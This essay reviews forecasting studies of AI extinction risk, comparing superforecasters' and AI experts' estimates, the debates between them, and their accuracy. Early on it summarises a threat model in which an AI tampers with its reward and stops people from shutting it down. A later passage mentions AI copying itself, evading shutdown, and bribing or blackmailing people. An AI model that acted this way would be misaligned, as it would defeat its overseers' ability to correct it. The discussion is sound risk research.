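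Sceptics asked why an AI would want to harm people. They argued that it might regard humans the way humans regard ants, or find them useful and prefer to control them. If it wanted raw materials, it could find far more in space than on Earth.

The worried forecasters replied that an AI could be dangerous without any ill will. One team's AI expert argued roughly as follows:

1. Developers train an AI to earn a reward, a score meant to reflect how well it does what they want.
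2. A capable enough AI may find it easier to tamper with the score than to do the work.
3. People who noticed would want to reprogram the AI or shut it down.
4. The AI would foresee this, and could protect its reward only by preventing people from interfering.

The fourth step leads to a loss of human control, but not necessarily to mass killing, because an AI might need to stop only the few people able to shut it down. Other forecasters suggested how people might then die. The AI might keep turning the Earth's resources into computing power to raise its score, or rival AIs might fight over the planet and kill people as a by-product. People have never tried to exterminate raccoons, but they have wiped out many other species by taking over their habitats.

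Arguments about AI's motives bear on how likely a catastrophe is, but hardly at all on when it would happen. A forecaster who thinks AI will have no reason to harm people should give low probabilities for both 2030 and 2100.

### Whether people would keep control

Some forecasters expected AI progress to be sudden. They argued that once an AI could do AI research, it could improve itself, and the improved version could do the same. One forecast was that this loop would start after computing power had grown by another 5 to 15 orders of magnitude, or after an equivalent improvement in algorithms. Others cited GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, which could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to.

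Hadshar lists no direct arguments for gradual progress, though sceptics who thought AGI would need several breakthroughs presumably expected slower progress. A sudden jump would make AGI arrive sooner, but more importantly it would increase the risk, because people would have fewer chances to correct a mistake. One team worried that someone might get AGI unexpectedly just by making a model four times larger.

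Optimists thought safety research would keep pace, because the subject was attracting so much attention and because AI systems could act as checks on one another. One team added that forecasters tend to underestimate defences when they have no base rate. Pessimists thought safety research was already falling behind. One of them cited a competition run by the forecasting company Hypermind, while admitting that it was an isolated piece of evidence. Forecasters in that competition underestimated AI progress on most tests but overestimated it on the only one related to safety.

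The teams also disagreed about regulation. Optimists expected governments to act once the danger was clear. They also expected people to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, where they saw no benefit in faster decisions. Pessimists replied that armed forces already wanted faster decisions and that companies would hand over control because it was efficient. Some also feared that people would discount the threat because it sounds strange, or neglect it because of more immediate worries such as cancer and car accidents. These arguments apply to catastrophe as much as to extinction, and they could explain why two people who expect AGI in the same year give very different estimates of the risk.

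They also make it harder to say who the relevant experts are. A reader of Hadshar's post argued that a disaster caused by a rogue AI would involve a struggle with humanity, and that people who build software have no special insight into how it would end. Another replied that geopolitical forecasters can rely on base rates, whereas AI is technical and the dangerous systems don't exist yet. AI experts are probably better at judging whether scaling will work or progress will be sudden, but it is less clear that they can predict what governments and armies will do.

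### What four months of debate changed

Teammates' votes decided who won the prizes for good explanations. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris how the medians for one question moved between the first private forecasts and the last:

| AI extinction by 2100 | First forecasts | Final forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Difference in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
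| Experts ÷ superforecasters | 12 | 8 |

The gap halved when measured in percentage points but shrank by only a third when measured as a ratio. Karger called persuasion "largely a wash". The convergence on this question is statistically significant if one treats the forecasts as independent. They were not independent, because teammates read one another's arguments, and Karger advised against relying on the result.

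The gap narrowed only because the experts moved towards the superforecasters, who themselves moved further from the experts' starting point. The experts may have found the sceptics' arguments convincing. Karger also suggests that news of growing interest in AI safety may have reassured them.

Being outnumbered may also have influenced the experts. Given the dropout rates, about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts from all fields finished the tournament. McCluskey thinks the imbalance put mild peer pressure on the experts, and that superforecasters had more practice at turning general knowledge into probabilities. The fall in the experts' median is therefore weak evidence that the sceptics had the better arguments.

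Nor did the debate produce agreement within the groups, whose members' final forecasts of AI extinction still differed by many orders of magnitude.

Some forecasters changed their minds, usually after learning something new. An expert who replied to McCluskey's post recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by mentioning things they had not considered and correcting misreadings of the questions. One superforecaster doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect, and McCluskey helped by pointing to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject. McCluskey's own largest change was to the estimated chance of extinction from natural disasters by 2100, which rose from 0.01% to 2% after the organisers confirmed that an alien invasion would count as a natural disaster.

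Other exchanges were unproductive. Karger remembers experts citing Ord's estimates and superforecasters dismissing them as one philosopher's opinion. The two sides did not recognise the same authorities, and an appeal to authority gives the other side nothing new to examine.

The two groups' forecasts did not always improve when they converged. The experts' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment by 2030 fell from $10 billion to $180 million, much closer to the superforecasters' median. Few people answered, so one or two of them could have caused much of the fall. McCluskey, who had forecast $12 billion, noted in 2023 that estimates of the cost of a single forthcoming model were already as high as $150 million.

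OpenAI's release of GPT-4, a much better AI system, in March 2023 apparently changed little. Two months later, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts. They mostly did not, according to a blog post that a reader quoted under Hadshar's article.

### Why rational forecasters might fail to agree

Karger and colleagues write that this result would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, who revise a starting probability by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. But such agents can see the same evidence and still disagree if they started with different probabilities. Evidence that halves the odds of extinction moves a 6% forecast to about 3.1% and a 0.5% forecast to about 0.25%, so the first is still about 12 times the second.

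It is puzzling that few forecasters changed their minds, because each also learned what the others believed. When a careful person who has studied the same question gives a probability 12 times higher, a forecaster should wonder what they have missed and move towards that estimate, unless they think the other person's judgement is almost uninformative. After months of discussion, many participants on both sides behaved as if they thought this about their opponents.

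Karger and colleagues find the result less puzzling if the participants were "boundedly rational", meaning they had limited time and attention and looked for evidence to support what they already thought. People can do this more comfortably when nobody will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, the researchers note that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

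The first finding need not be a sign of bias, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. As Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, a flat line and the start of an exponential curve look similar. The second finding is better evidence of bias, because it shows that these participants misjudged what others thought, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about AI. The superforecasters faced no early test of their forecasts for 2100 either, so they were just as free to look only for evidence that supported their views.

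The institute later ran an eight-week study to test whether more careful discussion would bring the two sides together.

### A general outlook on risk

People who gave high probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give high probabilities for nuclear and biological ones. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggests that forecasters have an underlying belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. If so, arguments about scaling laws or reward were unlikely to change many minds, because they did not address that belief.

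The correlation could also have other causes. The risks may be linked, since many forecasters thought AI might cause harm through a nuclear war or a pandemic. Some people may also write larger numbers than others when they mean "unlikely", which would raise all their answers. Karger thinks it is impossible to tell whether the dangers are connected or whether some people are too gloomy and others too cheerful.

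AI and politics have almost no influence on whether asteroids strike or volcanoes erupt. If the forecasters most worried about AI also gave these events unusually high probabilities, that would suggest that they tend to give high probabilities in general or believe humanity is fragile.

General outlook can't explain the whole gap between experts and superforecasters. Nuclear experts were twice as pessimistic as superforecasters about nuclear catastrophe. Even if experts of every kind were pessimistic to the same degree, a nearly threefold difference in the forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 would remain unexplained.

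### What participants and reviewers criticised

McCluskey met nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, the technology behind modern AI, and felt as well informed about AI risk as any of the experts. He wondered whether most of the changes of mind were "the blind leading the blind". But McCluskey dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants, and the institute says its experts included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories. A participant sceptical of AI risk complained that most of the worried forecasters understood machine learning only superficially. If both complaints are fair, many of the arguments about AI were between people who could not settle the technical points.

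McCluskey also thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly. They asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred a long argument about when AGI would become dangerous if its goals were wrong, and how quickly it would go from human to superhuman ability. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but McCluskey found that discussion added little after the first couple of weeks.

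Other participants were harsher in comments that a reader collected under Hadshar's post. One said only about a third of their team joined the discussion, and one member thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another recalled a forecaster who predicted that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. But a third participant found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages, so quality evidently varied from team to team.

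Karger accepts part of this criticism. The organisers never put opponents in a room or on a video call, and nobody guided them towards the points where they disagreed. Comment threads also made it easy to ignore a difficult argument.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two assessments of the institute's report, *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). In *Deep Analysis*, which nobody has verified, the AI model Claude later compared the reviewers' suggestions with the published journal paper. According to that comparison, the reviewers criticised the lack of training for participants and said the confidence intervals did not properly capture the uncertainty. They also wanted a measure of how far the forecasts depended on one another, which would have helped test the apparent convergence.

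The researchers gave no written reply to the reviews, but their journal paper addresses one concern. *Deep Analysis* quotes a new passage comparing the tournament with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views after each round. The researchers concede that dropping anonymity after the first stage may have been a mistake, since people find it easier to change their minds when they haven't committed themselves in public. Usernames would not have solved this problem, because teammates could still see when someone with a familiar username backed down.

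The reviewers also asked whether the researchers had accounted enough for dropouts, which the journal paper covers more briefly than the original report did. Dropouts could have affected the debate as well as the medians. If the most worried experts tended to leave before the mixed teams formed, the superforecasters would have heard a milder case for AI risk. Participants who skipped the later survey had tended to give higher risk estimates than those who answered it, which is weak evidence of this.

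## The follow-up study that tested why the two sides disagree

Karger and colleagues found that four months of argument in the tournament had left both sides largely unmoved. In April and May 2023, the institute therefore brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents first show that they can state each other's views fairly, then try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

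The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had each given AI extinction by 2100 less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The institute found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and expected each to put the risk above 10%.

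The participants argued in writing on an online platform, as in the tournament, but opponents also met in pairs on video calls every two weeks, usually with a moderator. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them joined question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

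The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A collapse would count if it began before 2100 and, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or world GDP below $1 trillion a year, about 1% of its 2022 level. The tournament's extinction question required the population to fall below 5,000, but the fall did not have to be permanent. Only the follow-up would therefore count a permanent collapse to 500,000 people, and only the tournament would count a fall to 4,000 followed by recovery. The follow-up's forecasts are most comparable to the tournament's extinction forecasts, but the two are not interchangeable.

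| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously since the release of GPT-4.

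One sceptic multiplied their forecast by ten after considering how it might change. They saw about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards. They raised it immediately because a forecast should already reflect any increase the forecaster expects to make later.

### Whether the two sides had failed to engage

The follow-up gives some evidence that the superforecasters understood the case for AI risk, which some readers of the tournament's results had doubted. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's description of the other side's arguments mostly matched what the other side wrote. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) was technically difficult and expected competition to make developers careless. The concerned group knew that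 the sceptics thought killing everyone would be hard and distrusted theories without real examples.

The match was imperfect. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics left out one of the concerned group's listed arguments, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own favourite argument was the reverse, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

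Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because listing an opponent's arguments is a fairly easy test of understanding. The sceptics had also completed the whole tournament and still put the chance of extinction below 1%, so the institute had recruited people whom these arguments had already failed to persuade.

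### Measuring how far a question narrows a disagreement

The follow-up study tested whether the groups disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things by 2030. If so, events over the next few years should bring them together. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", mostly events by 2030 that might change people's minds, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants gave the probability of the event and their forecast of existential catastrophe if the event happened. The researchers then used the law of total probability to calculate the forecast if the event did not happen.

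A perfect crux is a question whose answer would completely resolve a disagreement. Suppose two people agree that catastrophe is almost certain if some event happens and almost impossible if it doesn't. If they disagree only about whether the event will happen, they will agree about the risk once they find out.

The best real question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Here are the answers of one sceptic and one concerned participant, under the study's pseudonyms.

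| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if METR does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

1. Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is, so the researchers combine their views. They convert each probability to odds, 0.176 and 0.460, and take the geometric mean, √(0.176 × 0.460) = 0.285. Those odds equal a probability of 22.2%.
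2. The expected gap once the answer is known is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 points.
3. That is one point less than the present gap of 22.7, a reduction of about 4.6%.

The researchers' own measure is logarithmic, so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than a move from 15.1% to 15.2%. For two forecasts *p* and *q*, the disagreement is

(*p* − *q*) × [ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))]

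For Blake and Yael, this measure is 1.13 now and would average 1.07 once they knew the answer. The published reduction is 5.35%, the median across the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The researchers translate this into a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 points.

### Why the best question closes so little of the gap

If METR finds the abilities, Yael's forecast rises by almost eight points and Blake's by 0.02 points, so the gap between them widens. It narrows only if METR does not find them and Yael's forecast falls. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from concerned participants becoming less worried as years pass without alarming evidence.

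The sceptics also couldn't consistently expect to raise their forecasts by much, because a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts a person might hold later, weighted by their probability. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median sceptic would have raised the forecast tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance.

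A low score therefore means only that the sceptics did not expect anything by 2030 to change their minds, not that nothing could. The study also tested events one at a time, and several surprises together might have a much larger effect.

The conditional forecasts behind these scores were unstable, so the 5% figure is best read as "small" rather than as a precise estimate. One question described two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, concerned participants gave a median forecast of 37% for existential catastrophe following such incidents. When the institute asked them to spend an hour on the question, the median was 17%, below the 25% they had started with. Concerned participants also often predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet some lowered those forecasts during the study because of the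 political response to AI.

The institute might have missed better questions. McCaslin and colleagues looked for them in a separate study by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person which events would change their forecast of human extinction caused by AI by 2100, then built "conditional trees", diagrams showing how the forecast would change depending on whether each event happened. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions.

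Eight superforecasters judged the questions by "value of information", which is how much a person expects to learn about the risk from the answer. The maximum is what the person would learn from being told for certain whether AI causes extinction. Among questions due to resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The website questions were fairly easy to beat, because people there generally choose questions that interest them rather than ones that would help predict extinction.

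The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites. The second-highest, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's rights by 2030, for example by stopping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. These scores measure how much individuals learn, so they can't be compared directly with the 5% for Blake and Yael. But if these superforecasters would learn so little about 2100, on average, from whether AI causes mass deaths by 2050, a single event by 2030 was unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

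### Agreement on powerful AI, disagreement on what follows

The two groups in the follow-up nearly agreed on the chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic put it at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%.

The institute asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

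The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. AI might still need people for some important tasks, just as self-driving cars had struggled with the last few difficult situations. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and AI might run short of useful training data. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive, an outcome to which the sceptics gave a median probability of 20.4% by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that an AI without robots could act through computer systems or by bribing and blackmailing people.

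In the tournament, different expectations about AGI explained only a small part of the gap in extinction forecasts for 2100. The follow-up suggests that disagreement about how long it would take to get from AI that can do most mental work to AI that people can no longer control may matter more. One sceptic told an opponent that their own view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

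The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes that AI, or people's misuse of it, might cause over the next thousand years: human extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Chance of at least one bad outcome | Before 2100 | 2100–2200 | 2200–3023 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 7.6% | 12% | 20% | 30% |
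| Concerned | 35% | 3% | 1% | 40% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the sceptics as spreading the risk more evenly over time, which is true compared with the concerned group. However, the sceptics' medians imply hazard rates of about 0.10% a year before 2100, 0.14% in the following century and 0.035% in the last period, which is more than 800 years long. The sceptics apparently expected the danger to peak in the 22nd century and then decline.

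### Whether the dispute is mainly about when

The thousand-year question changed the outcome as well as the deadline, so the totals of 30% and 40% don't show that the two sides agree about the danger and disagree only about the date. The study's other forecasts help separate the effects of the two changes.

| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned | Concerned ÷ sceptics | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
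| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 |
| Over 60% of humanity dead within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the broader bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the broader bad outcomes by 3023 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

Measured as the ratio between the two sides' forecasts, most of the convergence comes from changing the outcome. Replacing existential catastrophe with the broader set of outcomes, while keeping the 2100 deadline, cuts the ratio from 167 to 4.6. That is about three quarters of the total narrowing on a logarithmic scale, and extending the deadline by centuries accounts for the rest. In percentage points, however, the broader outcomes widen the gap, and only the longer deadline narrows it. The contribution of each change might also differ if the deadline were extended first.

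Extinction caused by AI also makes up a much smaller share of the sceptics' total than of the concerned group's. The sceptics' medians for extinction by 2100 through deliberate human misuse of AI, an AI's own intent or an accident add up to about 0.06%, less than 1% of their 7.6% for all the bad outcomes. The concerned group's medians add up to 15.5%, nearly half of their 35%. The sceptics may have worried most about a world in which people's misuse of AI makes life miserable. They gave this a 4% chance by 2100, twice the concerned group's 2%.

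So the two groups disagreed about more than timing. The evidence that they disagreed about timing is stronger for AI's rise to dominance, where their median dates are four centuries apart, than for extinction. But the dominance question is a poor measure of how much danger participants expected, because some did not think AI displacing humans would necessarily be bad. Most research on forecasting accuracy also covers questions that resolve within two years, so a forecast of 30% for the next thousand years may reflect little more than a sense that anything could happen.

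### Different ways of reasoning

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the disagreement is about more than AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that elaborate predictions usually fail, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had wiped out many other species.

A concerned participant summed up the contrast as "default-success" against "default-failure". Suppose, for illustration, that an argument has five independent steps, each with a 70% chance of being true, so that the chance of all five being true is about 17%. A sceptic who thinks catastrophe requires five things to go wrong would put the risk of catastrophe at 17%, while an opponent who thinks survival requires five things to go right would put it at 83%. Both reason in the same way, but they reach opposite conclusions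 because they disagree about which outcome will happen by default.

Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether, in 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of that risk. If they did, the concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the sceptics' median would not change. The researchers who ran the study think participants probably assumed that people they trusted would change their minds only if there were good new evidence. They doubt that participants simply planned to copy their peers.

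This explanation has weaker support than the others because the study did not test it directly. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned the claim that the concerned group put more faith in long theoretical arguments. One pointed out that this would be a general difference in outlook only if the group reasoned the same way about other subjects, and that it might be special pleading if they did so only about AI. Another argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, whatever their usual habits, because they can't get the evidence from history. Comparing how the same people reason about an unrelated controversy would help settle this, and the researchers list it as future work.

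Each camp was also split over whether explosive economic growth by 2070 would raise or lower the risk of existential catastrophe. Ten participants told the institute it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four saw no effect. One concerned participant would have lowered their forecast because they reasoned that if humanity had survived a year of such growth, it had survived AGI.

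## What the resolved questions show about each group's accuracy

The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after the follow-up study, but by mid-2025 some of the tournament's shorter-run questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 38 resolved questions out of 172, apparently treating each date as a separate question. The 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

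The institute's 2025 assessment reports accuracy in standard deviations, which show how far someone's accuracy is from the typical participant's, relative to how much participants vary. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th if accuracy follows a bell curve. This difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had almost identical scores. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

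Two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and skill makes little difference to accuracy on such questions.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant to the 84th percentile. Weak evidence suggests that these medians were more accurate than assuming no change, but they were not more accurate than extrapolating trends. The AI risk forecasts are also medians, so they may be more accurate than a typical participant's forecast too. But a median only cancels errors in opposite directions, and most forecasters erred in the same direction on AI.

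### Faster progress than either group expected

The institute compared the forecasts with AI results on four tests. MATH has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The fourth test is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

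| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

If these figures are the chances of AI doing at least this well, an unbiased forecaster should average about 50% over many such questions. Both groups were well below that, so the experts were surprised too, though less than the superforecasters were.

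Multiplying the four ratios implies that the results were about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. This overstates the evidence for the experts' view of AI progress because the tests are not independent: a general improvement in language models raises scores on all of them. If the four results count as one piece of evidence, they favour the experts by a factor of only about three.

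The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but here their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Specialists may simply tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, a tendency that happened to make their forecasts more accurate on AI.

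Other forecasters had already made the same mistake of underestimating AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. The actual scores fell at the far upper end of what both AI experts and superforecasters had thought possible.

A later group of forecasters was more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the group's median forecasts were close to the results on four of five tests. On the fifth, a cybersecurity test called Cybench, the median was 20 percentage points too low, and Epoch suspects that some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend. Forecasters can evidently correct the kind of error made in the tournament, so the tournament's misses do not mean that AI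 progress is unpredictable.

### Spending on AI and the cost of computing

The tournament also asked how much the computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 would cost. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the superforecasters' median was $35 million. They gave only about a 5% chance to a figure above $70 million. The median of experts from all fields was $60 million, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

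The estimated cost of training a model depends on the accounting method. Campus Technology's *Industry Leading Academia in AI Research* (2024) quotes Stanford University estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Such estimates are based on the price of renting computers. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) finds that they are on average about twice as high as those based on the cost of buying the hardware, and probably overstate what developers pay.

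Halving the GPT-4 estimate gives $39 million, only slightly above the superforecasters' median. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, well before the deadline, and costs kept rising. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280-fold but harmful incidents rise 56 percent* gives $170 million for Meta's flagship model, up from $3 million for its predecessor. Half of $170 million is $85 million, which is more than the $70 million that superforecasters thought very unlikely.

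Many forecasters started from the cost of existing projects and added a modest amount. One team thought training costs had stayed at about $10 million for several years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google or to a shortage of training text. One suggestion was that researchers had been showing off and that companies would soon "come to their senses".

Forecasters who expected rapid growth could also be wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, though she later thought it less likely. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch's database, shows that the most expensive run as of July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

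Superforecasters expected computing to be more expensive than it was. By 2023, according to Epoch's estimate, a dollar bought about six times as much computation as their median forecast for the end of 2024. Part of the difference arises because the question asked for the retail price of a chip, and large companies pay less. But some participants also used outdated figures and unknowingly forecast future prices that were higher than prices at the time.

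Hadshar also calculates the rates of change implied by the superforecasters' medians, which the table compares with measured trends. The spending trend comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. The price trend comes from Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report*, which finds that the cost of a given level of hardware performance falls by 30% a year. The last trend is Epoch's estimate, as Hadshar quotes it.

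| | Superforecasters' medians | Measured trend |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | Doubles every 8.4 years | Doubles every 0.7 years |
| Price of computing | Halves every 4.1 years | Halves every 1.9 years |
| Computing needed for the same result | Halves every 1.6 years | Halves every 0.75 years |

These three trends multiply, because more money buys more computing, cheaper chips provide more computing per dollar, and better methods get more from each chip. The effective resources behind the largest AI system grow about ninefold each year on the measured trends, compared with a doubling on the superforecasters' figures.

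That comparison is somewhat unfair to the superforecasters, because their spending and price figures are averages for 2024 to 2050, and the recent growth in spending can't last that long. Within about 15 years, a training run that started at $100 million and grew 2.6-fold a year would cost more than the world economy produces in a year. So they may have expected fast growth at first and a plateau later. But the early years also count against their forecasts. Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive run grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, whereas doubling every 8.4 years would have raised it by about a third.

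During the tournament, after months of discussion with superforecasters, the experts cut their median forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment by 2030 from $10 billion to $180 million. If GPT-4 cost $39 million, a tenfold rise from there would put the largest run at about $390 million by mid-2026, already about twice the revised forecast. At the same pace, the cost would reach roughly $8 billion by the end of 2030, so the experts' original forecast now looks much better than their revised one.

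### What the underestimate means for the risk forecasts

If AI is advancing faster than forecasters expected, dangerous systems may also arrive sooner. Cotra's model, which estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing to train transformative AI, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The chance that they can afford it is about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100 with the superforecasters' forecasts as inputs, and 8%, 46% and 78% with Cotra's own. Spending growth accounts for more of the gap than any other input the tournament covered.

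Suppose the superforecasters had shared Cotra's expectations and had raised their forecasts of AI catastrophe in proportion.

| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Increase from Cotra's inputs | × 2.7 | × 2.3 | × 1.3 |
| Adjusted forecast | 0.027% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| AI experts' median | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The adjusted forecasts are still far below the experts'. The adjustment may be too large, because Cotra overestimated spending, or too small, because it leaves out the extra years in which AI could do harm if it arrives early. The experts also underestimated progress, so adjusting their forecasts in the same way would raise them too and preserve some of the gap.

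Test scores are also weak evidence of what a capable AI would do. A superforecaster who doubted that any AI would kill 800 million people could reasonably keep that view after an AI solved olympiad problems. In the follow-up study, sceptics and concerned participants agreed that AI would probably outperform people at most mental work by 2100, but their estimates of the probability of extinction differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

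It is reasonable to trust people who misjudged AI progress somewhat less on AI in general, but this changes the combined forecast only modestly. A reader who trusted the two groups equally would average their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 and get 7.1%. If the four AI tests count as a single piece of evidence favouring the experts by a factor of 2.8, the reader should now give the experts 74% of the weight, which raises the average to 9.4%. Even this increase assumes that being right about the speed of AI makes someone equally likely to be right about its dangers, which nobody has shown.

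AI became much more capable than expected, and no catastrophe followed. This is very weak evidence about the danger of later systems, because neither group expected a catastrophe so soon, though a sceptic could still see it as a reason to worry less.

### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

One of the tournament's original aims was to find out whether accurate short-run forecasters shared a view of long-run risk, and it found that they did not. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' median forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so neither the worried nor the sceptical participants can claim that the better forecasters agreed with them.

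A real connection could still exist, because 38 questions measure skill poorly when luck has a large effect and the participants are so similar. If a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill and the rest luck, the measured correlation would be half the true one. A true correlation of 0.2 would be measured as 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from zero when only about 110 people finished the tournament.

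The AI questions alone are not a fair test of who to believe about AI, because all four turned out the same way. The highest scores would go to whoever had expected the fastest progress, whether from good judgement or from enthusiasm. The comparison would also need questions on which AI did worse than expected.

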